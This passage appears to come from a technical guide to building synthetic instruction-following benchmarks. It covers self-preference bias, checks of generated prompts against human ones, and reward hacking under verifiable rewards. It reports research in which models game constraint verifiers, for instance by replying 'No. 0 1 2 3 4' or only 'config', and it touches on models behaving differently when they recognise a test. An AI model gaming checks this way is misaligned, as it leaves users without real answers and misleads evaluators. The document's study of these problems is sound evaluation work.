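| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model comes first on its own test, and Claude comes last on the other two. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the others' tests, so a negative number means that the test favours the model that wrote it. For Claude this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) / 2 = −0.55. The measure somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the other two tests also favour the models that wrote them, which lowers Claude's rank on those tests.

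The team also separated the two roles:

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts, and an independent metric scores the translations | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges translations of texts written by people | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Writes and judges | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

All three models showed more bias when they both wrote and judged than when they only wrote. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed even more bias when they only judged. This may be because the texts in that condition were different. The results suggest that changing the judge matters at least as much as changing the author.

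### Low diversity and the Chatbot Arena check

Xu and colleagues trace much of the bias from writing to repetitive texts. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts, four-word sequences were repeated at least ten times. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeats a single word dozens of times. Gemini's translation turned that passage into a normal sentence, and Gemini generally cleaned up its own faulty texts slightly more often than the other models did. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since Claude never fell into such loops and still had the largest bias when it both wrote and judged.

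Choosing more varied texts reduced self-bias. The team compared the 50 most repetitive texts from each model with the 50 most varied, using the independent metric. Self-bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.21 to slightly above zero for Claude. When the models also judged, the improvement was smaller for Claude and negligible for GPT-4.1, because variety reduces the bias that comes from writing the texts but not the bias that comes from judging.

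The next check used open-ended chat requests in the style of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. This is closer to instruction following, although models wrote the requests and judged the replies. In English, self-bias was −0.02 for Gemini, 0.01 for Claude and −0.21 for GPT-4.1, and results in Korean were similar. In Bemba, the figures were −0.39, −0.18 and −0.22 respectively. Xu and colleagues describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero, which doesn't fit GPT-4.1's results. However, the other two models also ranked better on GPT-4.1's English test than elsewhere, by 0.11 and 0.12, so only about 0.09 of its apparent bias is specific to GPT-4.1.

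The effect may be small in widely used languages partly because the scores were already close to the maximum. When the three models wrote, translated and judged Chinese texts, the average scores all fell between 5.54 and 6.00 on a scale of 1 to 6. Each model still scored itself highest, but by at most 0.05 points. Self-bias would be just as hard to see in an instruction-following test that most models pass, so a builder should look for it on prompts that the models often fail.

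### What carries over to instruction following

A constraint checked by a program needs no reference answer, which should remove the largest source of bias in Silencer's results. This is an inference from mathematics and language questions, but those results give a rough idea of how much bias would remain. In mathematics, subtracting the effect of the answers from the total bias leaves 0.01, while adding the effects of wording and content gives 0.045. With reference models averaging 60%, the remaining bias would be between about half a point and three points.

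The estimate doesn't cover filtering or judging, and it assumes that the verifier is correct and independent of the generator. If the generator also writes the checking code and misunderstands a constraint, the code can mark correct responses wrong. The generator may misread the constraint in the same way when it takes the test, and the code can then mark its wrong response correct.

The most direct test comes from EvolIF, the benchmark with conversations that end when the user loses patience. To avoid favouring one model family, Jia and colleagues had three models write the prompts, and programs check nine of its 12 groups of constraints. They report results separately for each author. The figures below are averages over conversations of the share of replies that met every constraint:

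| Model tested | Prompts by GPT-4.1 | Prompts by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompts by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 62.6% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.3% | 38.1% | 47.9% |

The models tested are newer models from the same families as those that wrote the prompts. Each scores highest on its own family's prompts, though for GPT-5 and Gemini the margin over the next-best set is only 0.2 points. Models average 59.3% on their own family's prompts and 56.1% on the others. Every model and every set of prompts counts once in the first average and twice in the second, so differences in ability and difficulty cancel out. The 3.2-point gap therefore estimates the average advantage a model gets from prompts written by its own family.

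That is weak evidence of bias. Each author wrote only 50 conversations, and the simulated users' styles varied at random between them. The result also depends on the measure. The advantage falls to 1.7 points if every reply counts equally, however long its conversation, and the three sets are again averaged. It disappears if the measure is the number of fully successful replies per conversation. The three models rank in the same order whichever author wrote the prompts.

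Two tests of other abilities also varied which model wrote the test data. For *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026), three models wrote instructions for the same kind of household task. GPT-5 mini succeeded on 12.6% of tasks with its own instructions and on 10.7% and 11.0% with the other two sets, while Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse with GPT-5 mini's instructions than with the other two sets. The paper finds that models have no strong advantage on their own instructions, which is fair, although the differences suggest a small one. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a test of how models weigh conflicting social roles, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash came first whether GPT-4.1 or a Gemini model wrote the data. This rules out a bias large enough to put GPT-4.1 first on its own data, but not a smaller one.

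Checking semantic constraints requires a model as judge, and that judge may favour its own responses. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned IFEval's constraints into yes/no questions for 12 judges and used IFEval's programs to find the judges' mistakes. They compared how often each judge wrongly passed a failed constraint in its own responses and in those of unrelated models. Eleven of the judges made this mistake more often with their own responses, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

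On HealthBench, a test of medical advice with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, after correction for its general leniency. A small Gemma model overrated its own by almost 11 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5. In the IFEval experiment, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

### One model in four roles

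The rubric half of ComplexIF shows how hard it is to detect self-bias afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks, filtered them, served as one of the three judges and came first. These are the task-level pass rates under each judge:

| Model | Judge: Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% | 72.9% |
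| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% | 71.5% |

Opus ranks first under all three judges, so its first place doesn't depend only on its own scores, though they may have helped. Opus scored its own responses 8.3 points above the average of the other two judges. It was lenient with every model, but it raised the 11 from other companies by only 4.8 points on average. Sonnet 4.6, a close relative of Opus, gained 8.0. The extra 3.5 points for Opus could be favouritism, or Opus might recognise merits in Claude's writing that the other judges miss. Either way, they add only about 1.2 points to its three-judge average, a third of its lead over Gemini.

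Changing the judge doesn't remove any advantage Opus gets from writing and filtering the tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter discarded 5% of the valid tasks because Opus never solved them, and that Gemini would have passed half of those. Restoring them would lower Opus to 72.7% and Gemini to 71.8%, shrinking Opus's lead from 3.6 points to 0.9. The paper doesn't report how many valid tasks the filter removed, so the effect could be much smaller or larger.

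Comparing these results with the other half of ComplexIF doesn't settle the question either. On the program-checked tasks, most of which GPT-5.4 generated, Opus comes third, behind two Gemini models. This is consistent with Opus benefiting from its own tasks, but also with it being better at tone and personas than at counting words.

The appendices contain two relevant checks, but neither tests whether Opus has an advantage on the rubric tasks. In the first, Xu and colleagues examined whether GPT-OSS 120B favours itself as a judge. It scored itself 2.8 points higher than the other judges did on average, but it gave two unrelated weak models even larger boosts, so the researchers found no clear sign of self-preference. The second check, described in the section on faulty prompts, compares the two generators' program-checked tasks. It doesn't show whether Opus gained more than other models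 on its own tasks. Testing for an advantage on rubric tasks would require other models to write tasks from the same seeds.

### Building a generator-by-model matrix

A builder can measure self-bias by having several models write versions of the test and giving every version to every model:

1. Give each generator the same seeds, topics and constraints, and ask for the same number of prompts.
2. Use the same verifiers throughout, with a judge from outside the group for semantic constraints.
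3. Let each generator filter its own prompts to measure writing and filtering together. To isolate the writing, repeat the process with one panel filtering everything.
4. Run all the models on all the prompts and put the pass rates in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each generator.

Here is an invented example with three models:

| Model tested | Prompts by A | Prompts by B | Prompts by C |
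|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 58% | 64% |
| B | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| C | 54% | 48% | 60% |

B's prompts are hard for every model, so the fact that B does worst on them doesn't show that it is free of bias. As with EvolIF, comparing the diagonal with the other cells corrects for this difficulty. The diagonal averages 62.3% and the other cells 57.3%, so models have an average advantage of 5 points on their own prompts.

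The same idea gives each model's advantage on its own prompts. B scored 60% on A's prompts. Model C scored 6 points lower on B's prompts than on A's, so B's expected score on its own prompts is 54%. Starting from B's 60% on C's prompts, with A as the comparison, also gives 54%. B scored 57% on its own prompts, an advantage of 3 points. The same calculation gives A and C advantages of 6 points each. With real data the two predictions will usually differ, and the builder can average them.

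These estimates need many prompts. If any two models disagree on 30% of the prompts and each generator writes 500, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.4 points for the average advantage and ±5.4 for a single model's. Chance would then be unlikely to explain the average of 5 points, but it could explain B's 3. The same calculation for EvolIF gives Gemini an advantage of 9 points, DeepSeek an advantage of 7 and GPT-5 a disadvantage of 6. There is no obvious reason for GPT-5 to do worse on its own family's prompts, so its figure mainly reflects the noise in small samples.

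### Excluding, rotating or pooling the generators

The simplest solution, which requires no matrix, is to exclude the generator from the ranking. It makes sense to exclude closely related models too, since Pombal and colleagues found that some judges also favour models from their own family. The drawback is that the test can't rank the generator, which may be one of the strongest models available.

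Rotation keeps every model in the ranking but scores each one only on prompts that others wrote. In the example, A averages 61% on the prompts by B and C, B averages 60% on those by A and C, and C averages 51%. This introduces a new error, because B's prompts are hard and B is the only model not scored on them. Replacing each model's result on its own prompts with the predicted result corrects this. The scores become 62%, 58% and 52%, and A's lead over B grows from one point to four.

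Pooling all the prompts gives every model the same test, and the scores are then 64%, 59% and 54%. With three generators, a third of each model's advantage remains, which is 2 points for A and C and 1 for B. This barely affects comparisons between the three, but a fourth model that wrote none of the prompts would be at a disadvantage of 1 to 2 points. Using more generators reduces the advantage further, as in Silencer.

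If nobody needs a score for the generator, it is best to leave it out of the test. Otherwise, a sensible default is to pool instructions from at least three generators made by different companies and publish the full matrix alongside the scores. If the matrix shows that models do clearly better on their own instructions, the builder can use the predicted scores to correct for this.

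## Checking whether model-written prompts can stand in for people's

A test free of self-bias can still mislead if its prompts differ from those that people write. Whether generated prompts can replace people's depends on whether they are valid, as hard, and as varied and natural as the prompts people write, and whether they rank models in the same order. A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, five hundred clear requests for birthday poems would be valid but not varied, and a test that is far too easy might still put the models in the right order.

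### Two reading tests rewritten by a model

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had a model recreate two tests that people had written, DROP and CondaQA. Both ask questions about Wikipedia passages. DROP's questions require reasoning about quantities, such as subtracting or sorting. CondaQA's questions are about negation, and each comes with four versions of its passage: the original, one that words the negation differently, one that changes what the negation applies to, and one that removes it. One CondaQA passage describes a fire that spared a man's guitar and car. In an edited version, the fire spares only the car, which changes the answer to whether he could still use the guitar.

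Gill and colleagues generated questions with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Prompts based on the instructions for the original human annotators produced mostly invalid questions. The team then broke the work into steps, had the model write eight questions for each passage, and used further model calls to pick one that met the guidelines. With this process, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. An earlier check of 16 DROP questions had found no faults. At a true validity rate of 88.7%, that would happen about one time in seven, so 16 questions are too few to approve a pipeline.

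Sixteen language researchers then compared generated items with human ones, without knowing which was which, and chose those that better fitted the guidelines. They slightly preferred the generated questions in both tests, though the percentages for CondaQA are consistent with a vote of just 11 to 10. They preferred the human versions when the task was to add a reasoning step to a DROP question. Counting only the generated items that everyone considered valid, the researchers preferred the generated versions in all six comparisons, but this favours the model because nobody removed the weak human items.

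The researchers accepted only 58.1% of the human-written CondaQA questions as valid, compared with 64.5% of the generated ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that people interpreted the guidelines more freely and added flourishes, while the model produced simpler items that followed the guidelines closely.

### Easier questions and a changed ranking

Five models answered both versions of each test. Each cell shows the score on the human version and then on the generated one:

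| Model | DROP, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) | CondaQA, single questions | CondaQA, all four passages right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 → 81.8 | 76.7% → 79.7% | 39.5% → 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 → 84.8 | 69.8% → 84.1% | 37.2% → 47.7% |
| o3-mini | 74.3 → 90.9 | 72.4% → 83.1% | 41.9% → 52.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 → 74.6 | 81.0% → 81.4% | 51.2% → 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 → 75.8 | 70.7% → 76.3% | 39.5% → 38.6% |

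The generated questions were easier in nearly every comparison. Self-bias is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo gained no more than the other models. The clearest exception is Llama, which did much worse on the generated CondaQA when it had to get all four passages right. Its scores on single questions hardly changed, though, and its DROP score rose by 24 points.

On CondaQA, GPT-4o's rank went from last to first on single questions, and Llama's went from first to last on complete sets of four. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human ones even for comparing models. However, the DROP scores in the table put the five models in the same order in both versions.

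These samples are small. The CondaQA percentages are consistent with 43 human sets and 44 generated ones, which would mean Llama solved 22 of the human sets and 16 of the generated ones. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about ±21 points, so the exception may be chance. Some of the changes in rank may be chance too, and two samples of human questions of this size might also give different results.

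The size of the gap on DROP is also uncertain. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that scores on their human sample look low. On a larger set of human DROP questions, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9, only 7 and 4 points below their scores on the generated version. The smaller comparison is fairer in one respect, because both versions use the same passages. But the paper describes a filter only for the generated questions, which were kept if at least two of three people agreed on the answer. This filter probably removed some of the hard ones.

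The generator is more than two and a half years old, and a newer one might well write harder questions. Also, a reading question in DROP is hard because of what it asks, while an instruction-following prompt, such as a request for a notice about a lift, is hard mainly because of its constraints, which the test builder can tighten. The result therefore applies more directly to tests in which a model writes the criteria as well as the request. It also applies to quality checks in general, since readers can't tell how hard prompts are for a model from finding them clear and well made.

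### Two rankings that mostly survived

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Its method has several models write questions about a document, then discards questions whose supporting quotations don't match the text. The team recreated seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each, for less than $15 in total, and tested eight models on both versions. The new questions were harder, but ranking the models by average score gave the same order (a rank correlation of 1.00).

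That correlation was calculated from seven data points, although the paper describes eight models. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation was only 0.30. Differences in how hard the subjects are may partly explain the low figure, since astronomy could be easier than anatomy on one test and harder on the other without changing how the models rank on either. Still, a model's score in one subject on the new test is a poor guide to its MMLU score in that subject.

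The YourBench versions of the MMLU questions may also look harder partly because some are faulty. When annotators checked 2,000 YourBench questions from other documents, about 85% were valid. If the MMLU versions had the same fault rate and models guessed among four answers on the faulty questions, a model that answered 80% of the valid questions correctly would score about 72% overall. Models may also have seen the original MMLU questions in training, which would make the new ones look harder by comparison.

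For instruction following, the nearest evidence is the comparison of ComplexIF with IFBench. Xu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on both:

| Model | IFBench, strict | Rank | ComplexIF | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.0% | 1 | 27.5% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.0% | 2 | 22.2% | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 43.3% | 3 | 28.8% | 1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 37.0% | 4 | 23.5% | 3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 36.7% | 5 | 20.1% | 5 |
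| Qwen3.5 9B | 34.7% | 6 | 15.8% | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28.3% | 7 | 14.8% | 7 |

If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models, the Spearman rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here the squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60 / 336 = 0.82. Random rankings of seven models would agree this well only about 2% of the time, so the two tests' rankings are almost certainly correlated. The strength of the correlation is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.97.

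Most of the agreement also comes from the three weakest models, which rank the same in both lists. Among the top four, the correlation is zero. This may be noise, since each IFBench score has a margin of about ±5.6 points, and IFBench's other three scoring methods give correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. Still, the 0.82 correlation is little help in choosing between the best models.

ComplexIF also uses 54 of IFBench's 58 constraint types, with the same checking code, so a model that is good at those constraints should do well on both tests, whoever wrote the requests. The comparison suggests that moving the constraints into a synthetic conversation largely preserves the ranking of models. It is much weaker evidence on whether a test with model-written requests and its own constraints would agree with one that people wrote.

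Even a high correlation between independent tests can be misleading. In *WILDIFEVAL*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built an instruction-following test from real chats. Its ranking of models had a correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.82 with IFEval's, but also with the rankings from MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The 14 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and large models beat small ones on almost any test. Agreement is more informative when the models are similarly strong and when it is clearly higher than agreement with a test of something else.

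### Whether the prompts look like people's

Realism depends partly on wording. A chat model asked to write a "realistic user prompt" tends to produce text that another model can identify as synthetic. Researchers have had more success with base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a description of a prompt to write, then asked a judge to distinguish the results from real messages in WildChat. A base model given many examples, and base models trained on pairs of descriptions and prompts, fooled the judge much more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, even when Haiku was also given many examples. The advantage may not hold for every kind of request, as all the generators did worse on coding prompts.

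Better wording doesn't necessarily make a whole conversation realistic. The same researchers added one of these generators to Petri, an open-source program that plays the user in safety audits of other models. They showed a judge a test conversation and a real one and asked which was the test. When the judge saw only the user's first message, the generator raised its error rate from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the judge saw the full conversation, the generator didn't raise the error rate. The judge relied mostly on how harmful the scenarios were and how they escalated over several messages. These audits tested for excessive agreement with users, some of them vulnerable, so the scenarios were more conspicuous than a request for a notice. But multi-turn tests of instruction following may have the same problem, because a program decides when each constraint appears.

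In 2022 Anthropic published a large set of multiple-choice questions about the risky tendencies of AI systems, about a third of them written by people and the rest by models. The two kinds were supposed to measure the same things, but other researchers later found that Claude 3 Haiku's answers to them differed by 23 percentage points on average. The gap was wider on questions about seeking power, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer 25% of the time when people had written the question and 88% when a model had. A simple classifier could also separate the two kinds almost perfectly from their embeddings.

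The average gap in answers shrank to 2 or 3 points when the researchers generated new questions with a 2024 model and gave it common topics extracted from the human questions. The newer model wasn't enough on its own. Even with the topics, the classifier was right about 70% of the time. The researchers left the topics out of their final version because they didn't want to copy the limits of the human set, which a judge had rated lower for quality than the model-written one. Someone building a test can likewise take topics from real users, which makes the test more representative of those users, or from a taxonomy, which may cover needs that the sampled users didn't have.

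Generators also differ in the validity and variety of their questions. In the human check of YourBench, 96% of o3-mini's questions were valid, but they were among the least varied and often routine. Qwen2.5 32B produced the most varied questions, with somewhat lower validity. DeepSeek V3's questions did well on both measures.

The constraints may be the least natural part of a synthetic test. Lior and colleagues sorted 24,731 constraints from real chats into eight types. The most common type concerned content, such as what to include, avoid or emphasise. Word limits and formats, which dominate tests like IFEval, were less common. Some combinations were rare. For example, users often asked for a persona and a tone together, but seldom asked for either with a particular format. A program that draws constraint types independently will therefore produce many combinations that people rarely request.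 The test builder can correct for this by drawing combinations in the proportions found in real chats, but the test will then have fewer constraints that a program can check.

Making prompts sound natural can also make them harder to check exactly. For example, ComplexIF requires numbers to stay as digits, which makes its prompts more reliable but slightly easier to recognise as model-written.

### What a model might do when it recognises a test

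Safety researchers worry that a model could recognize a test and behave better than it does in use. In an instruction-following test, a learned habit is the more likely problem. Developers train models on many prompts with constraints like "exactly 2 times", so a model may count words carefully before answering a similar prompt, but not when someone writes "keep it short, 40 words tops". Its score would then overstate how well it follows users' instructions. The score could also be too low, if the model follows ordinary language better than puzzle-like prompts.

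The experiments on realism measure whether a judge can pick out the test when it sees a test and a real conversation side by side. None of them measures whether the tested model responds differently to the two. That model sees only one prompt, so it may not notice that the prompt is a test, and noticing may not change its response.

A builder can test directly for a difference in behaviour by taking real messages that contain a checkable constraint, having a model rewrite each one in the style of the synthetic test, and checking the responses to both versions with the same verifier. Suppose the model being tested passes on 70% of the real messages and 80% of the rewritten ones. That gap would show that the synthetic style overstates how often the model follows users' instructions. It wouldn't prove that the model recognised the test, since small changes of wording can have large effects on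 their own.

### Tests that people wrote

The obvious alternative is to pay people to write the test. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, did this on a large scale. AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts by experts working for the data company Surge AI, and the person who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric, which other people then reviewed. There are three kinds of prompt:

| Kind | Prompts | Average user and assistant exchanges | Average criteria | GPT-5's task-level pass rate |
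|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complex request | 402 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 86.9% |
| Instructions carried through a conversation | 736 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 73.9% |
| Instructions in a system prompt | 507 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 72.8% |

For the conversations, the experts chatted with a real model and wrote the last instruction in response to its replies. This avoids the scripted quality of a simulated user.

But prompts written by people aren't necessarily a representative sample. For AdvancedIF, He and colleagues kept only the prompts on which a model's final response had failed, so GPT-5's average of 77.9% doesn't mean that users would see it fail 22% of the time. This selection also disadvantages whichever model the experts used, just as a solvability filter favours the model that does the filtering. Human-written rubrics still need a judge, and AdvancedIF uses o3-mini, which reached an F1 of 0.72 against human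 verdicts in a separate check.

The rubric half of ComplexIF was developed from AdvancedIF's prompts. The two papers' results have no models in common, so they don't allow a direct comparison of human and synthetic prompts of the same type.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) introduces ComplexConstraints, a test that has fewer prompts but puts more work into each. The public test has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, about 21 per prompt. The tasks imitate professional work, such as drawing up a schedule in which some conditions depend on others. One expert writes the prompt and a reference response, the rubric is then written against that response, and a second expert reviews the result. The researchers also test each criterion by checking that the judge agrees with a person about a response, then editing the response so that the correct verdict changes and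 checking that the judge's verdict changes too. This exposed a problem with a rule against alliteration in a poem when the judge objected to the phrase "his heart". A builder could use the same check for model-written criteria.

This care kept the sample small, at 75 prompts. In June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 40.4% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh with 33.6%. With so few prompts, the margin of error on a score near 40% can be as large as ±11 points, so the order of those seven models is uncertain. Mehta and colleagues also used a pilot on a frontier model to adjust the difficulty, so the scores don't estimate how often models succeed in ordinary work.

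The two tests are less independent than they seem. Mehta and colleagues, who all work at Surge AI, point out that different people wrote the rubrics. But the company supplied AdvancedIF's prompts, so agreement between the tests could partly reflect its methods. Surge AI also sells this kind of work, so its case for expert rubrics is worth checking against results from elsewhere.

### Tests drawn from real chats

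Chat logs provide requests that nobody wrote for a test. Lior and colleagues drew the 7,523 tasks in WildIFEval from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations. They took the first message of each conversation and removed those that were toxic, about code or not in English. Llama 3.1 405B then estimated how likely each remaining message was to contain constraints, and they kept the top 10%. GPT-4o split these messages into separate constraints, averaging 3.25 per task, and DeepSeek-V3 judged models' responses.

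People wrote the requests, but models chose them, split them up and graded the answers. Keeping the top 10% favours messages that state their constraints openly, so the result is not a random sample of what users want. Splitting the requests can also introduce errors, which a judge then treats as part of the request. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge and also ranked first, though three other judges also put it first on a sample of 500 tasks. It scored about 0.7, meaning it met every constraint in roughly 70% of the tasks.

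Prompts written by people have faults that generated prompts would not have. Some of the tasks with many constraints are attempts to trick a model into producing harmful text, so a refusal may be the right response even though it fails every constraint. Others depend on obscure knowledge, such as spells from *Dungeons & Dragons*, so a model that follows instructions well can still fail them.

The same approach goes back at least to RealInstruct, a test from *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) with 302 real instructions that average 3.5 constraints each. WildIFEval reuses its prompts for finding and splitting constraints, though Lior and colleagues say that RealInstruct's data were never released. For *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2025) selected 1,024 difficult tasks from more than a million conversations and had models grade the responses with a checklist for each task. SEQUOR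 takes only its constraints from real chats. IFBench takes only its requests from them, which may be the best compromise for a builder who wants natural requests and exact checks.

All public logs are limited to what people typed into particular free chatbots at a particular time, and models may have trained on the logs since.

### Validating a synthetic set against a small human one

A builder doesn't have to choose between the two sources. A few hundred human requests are enough to check a much larger synthetic set for serious problems:

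1. Collect 150 to 300 requests from the people the test is meant to represent, or draw them at random from recent logs with permission. Remove faulty ones, but don't keep only those that models fail.
2. Note which constraints these people set and how often, and compare this with the constraint bank.
3. Attach constraints from the bank to both sets in the same proportions, with the same wording and verifiers. The requests are then the only difference. Check that each constraint suits its request, as the IFBench annotators did.
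4. Mix the two sets and have two people look for faults in each prompt without knowing where it came from. Ask them to guess its origin as well, and to note what gave it away.
5. Run at least ten models on both sets, including several of similar strength, and compare their pass rates for each type of constraint.
6. Compare the rankings, using the human set's agreement with itself as the standard.

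The last step needs some explanation, because two small sets of human prompts won't rank models identically either. Split the human set at random into two halves and calculate the correlation between the models' scores on them. Then calculate the correlation between one half and a synthetic sample of the same size. Repeat this many times and average the results. Here are two invented outcomes:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
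|---|---|---|
| One human half with the other | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| One human half with a synthetic sample | 0.84 | 0.58 |

In Test 1, the synthetic prompts predict the human ranking about as well as another batch of human prompts would. Without the first row for comparison, a correlation of 0.84 might have looked like a flaw in the synthetic set. In Test 2, the synthetic prompts rank the models differently from the human prompts, and the results by constraint type and the readers' notes may show why.

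A small set of human-written prompts isn't enough to detect small distortions. Suppose model A leads model B by 8 points on 500 synthetic prompts and by 2 points on 150 human-written ones. If one model passes and the other fails on about 30% of the prompts in each set, the margin of error on the 6-point difference between those leads is ±10 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts in each set, the margin would be about ±5 points.

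The next step depends on which check failed. If the synthetic prompts are easier than the human ones but rank the models in the same order, the builder can still use them to compare models and use the human set to estimate how often a model succeeds. If the two sets disagree on only a few kinds of request, the builder need only regenerate the prompts of those kinds, using topics from the human set. The builder should then check the new prompts against human requests that weren't used to regenerate them, and repeat the comparison when much stronger models appear.

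## Checking whether a high score means the request was carried out

Most verifiers check only the constraints, so a response that ignores what the user wanted can still get full marks, even on a test with sound prompts, no self-bias and natural wording. A test builder therefore has to check separately whether the model did the task.

### A pass without an answer

Suppose a model answers the puncture prompt with the word "tyre" 118 times and the word "valve" twice. The response has 120 words, uses "valve" the right number of times and contains no commas, so it passes all three checks.

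Strong models sometimes satisfy a verifier without carrying out the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. When the model received a request alone, it wrote a full explanation, which three LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the same request came with the condition that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". IFBench's verifier accepted this reply, but the judges rated it 2.00. The constraint allowed a full explanation, as long as it contained exactly five numbers.

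Yoon and colleagues then compared frontier models on IFBench, measuring constraint satisfaction with its loose task-level pass rate and response quality with the average rating from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model got high ratings for its answers to the bare requests. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, and they fell most for the models with the highest pass rates, so models that scored better on constraints tended to give worse answers. The constraint score alone doesn't show this, but it is the only measure of instruction following used by Artificial Analysis, which publishes widely used comparisons of models.

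### What a constraint should cost

Some loss of quality is reasonable, because the judges rated depth along with helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and creativity, and advice limited to 150 words can't have the depth of a full page. The judges also had to assess how well the response followed the constraints, so the rating doesn't purely measure how well the model answered the request.

The pattern across models could also arise without any neglect. Suppose two equally good models write answers that score 9 when they ignore a constraint and 6 when they obey it. Model A obeys in 80% of cases and averages 6.6. Model B obeys in 30% and averages 8.1. B appears to write better only because it ignores the constraint more often.

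A fairer comparison is to take only the responses that pass and check whether the model could have met the same constraint with a better answer. The published comparison of frontier models doesn't separate out the passing responses, but Yoon and colleagues made this comparison for models they trained themselves.

### Training on the same checks

Developers who use RLVR for instruction following usually reward the share of constraints that a response meets:

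r = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n,

where each v is a verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. The request appears nowhere in this formula. A model can therefore raise its reward by dropping whatever makes the constraints hard to meet, and that is often the answer itself. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way that its developers didn't intend.

Yoon and colleagues trained five small models this way: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. The 95,373 training prompts each had one to five constraints of the types in IFEval and IFTrain. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while response quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. One prompt asked what a piece of code does and required that no word appear more than five times in the answer. Qwen3-1.7B explained the code in three sentences and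 met the limit before training, but answered only "config" afterward.

The results for individual prompts show that the constraints alone don't explain the drop in quality. Where the model failed a prompt before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. Some of that drop may have come from meeting the constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts that the model passed both times, even though it had already met those constraints with better answers before training.

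Constraints on individual words, which were the hardest, led to the largest gain in constraint satisfaction, but also to the largest loss of quality and markedly shorter responses.

Released models show signs of the same thing. The open model family OLMo 3 includes published checkpoints from before and after its RLVR stage. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later checkpoint met more constraints and gave worse answers. That stage included other tasks, so the constraint rewards may not be the only cause. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also tended to combine high constraint scores with low quality, and their developers had used reinforcement learning for instruction following.

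### The term that the reward leaves out

Bayes' rule, which relates a conditional probability to its reverse, shows what is missing. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y a response. The probability that y is the right response to the full prompt is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The denominator is the same for every response, so it can't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms, the best response is the one that maximises

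log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The first term concerns whether the response meets the constraints, and the verifier is used as a proxy for it. The second term, which the usual reward omits, is the probability of giving that response to the request alone, without the constraints. Clear advice on a puncture is a fairly likely reply to "How do I fix it?", but 120 unrelated words are extremely unlikely, even if they include "valve" twice and have no commas. The verifier gives both replies the same reward.

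The model from before training can estimate the missing term. Yoon and colleagues take the average log-probability per token,

ℓ = (1 / |y|) × Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

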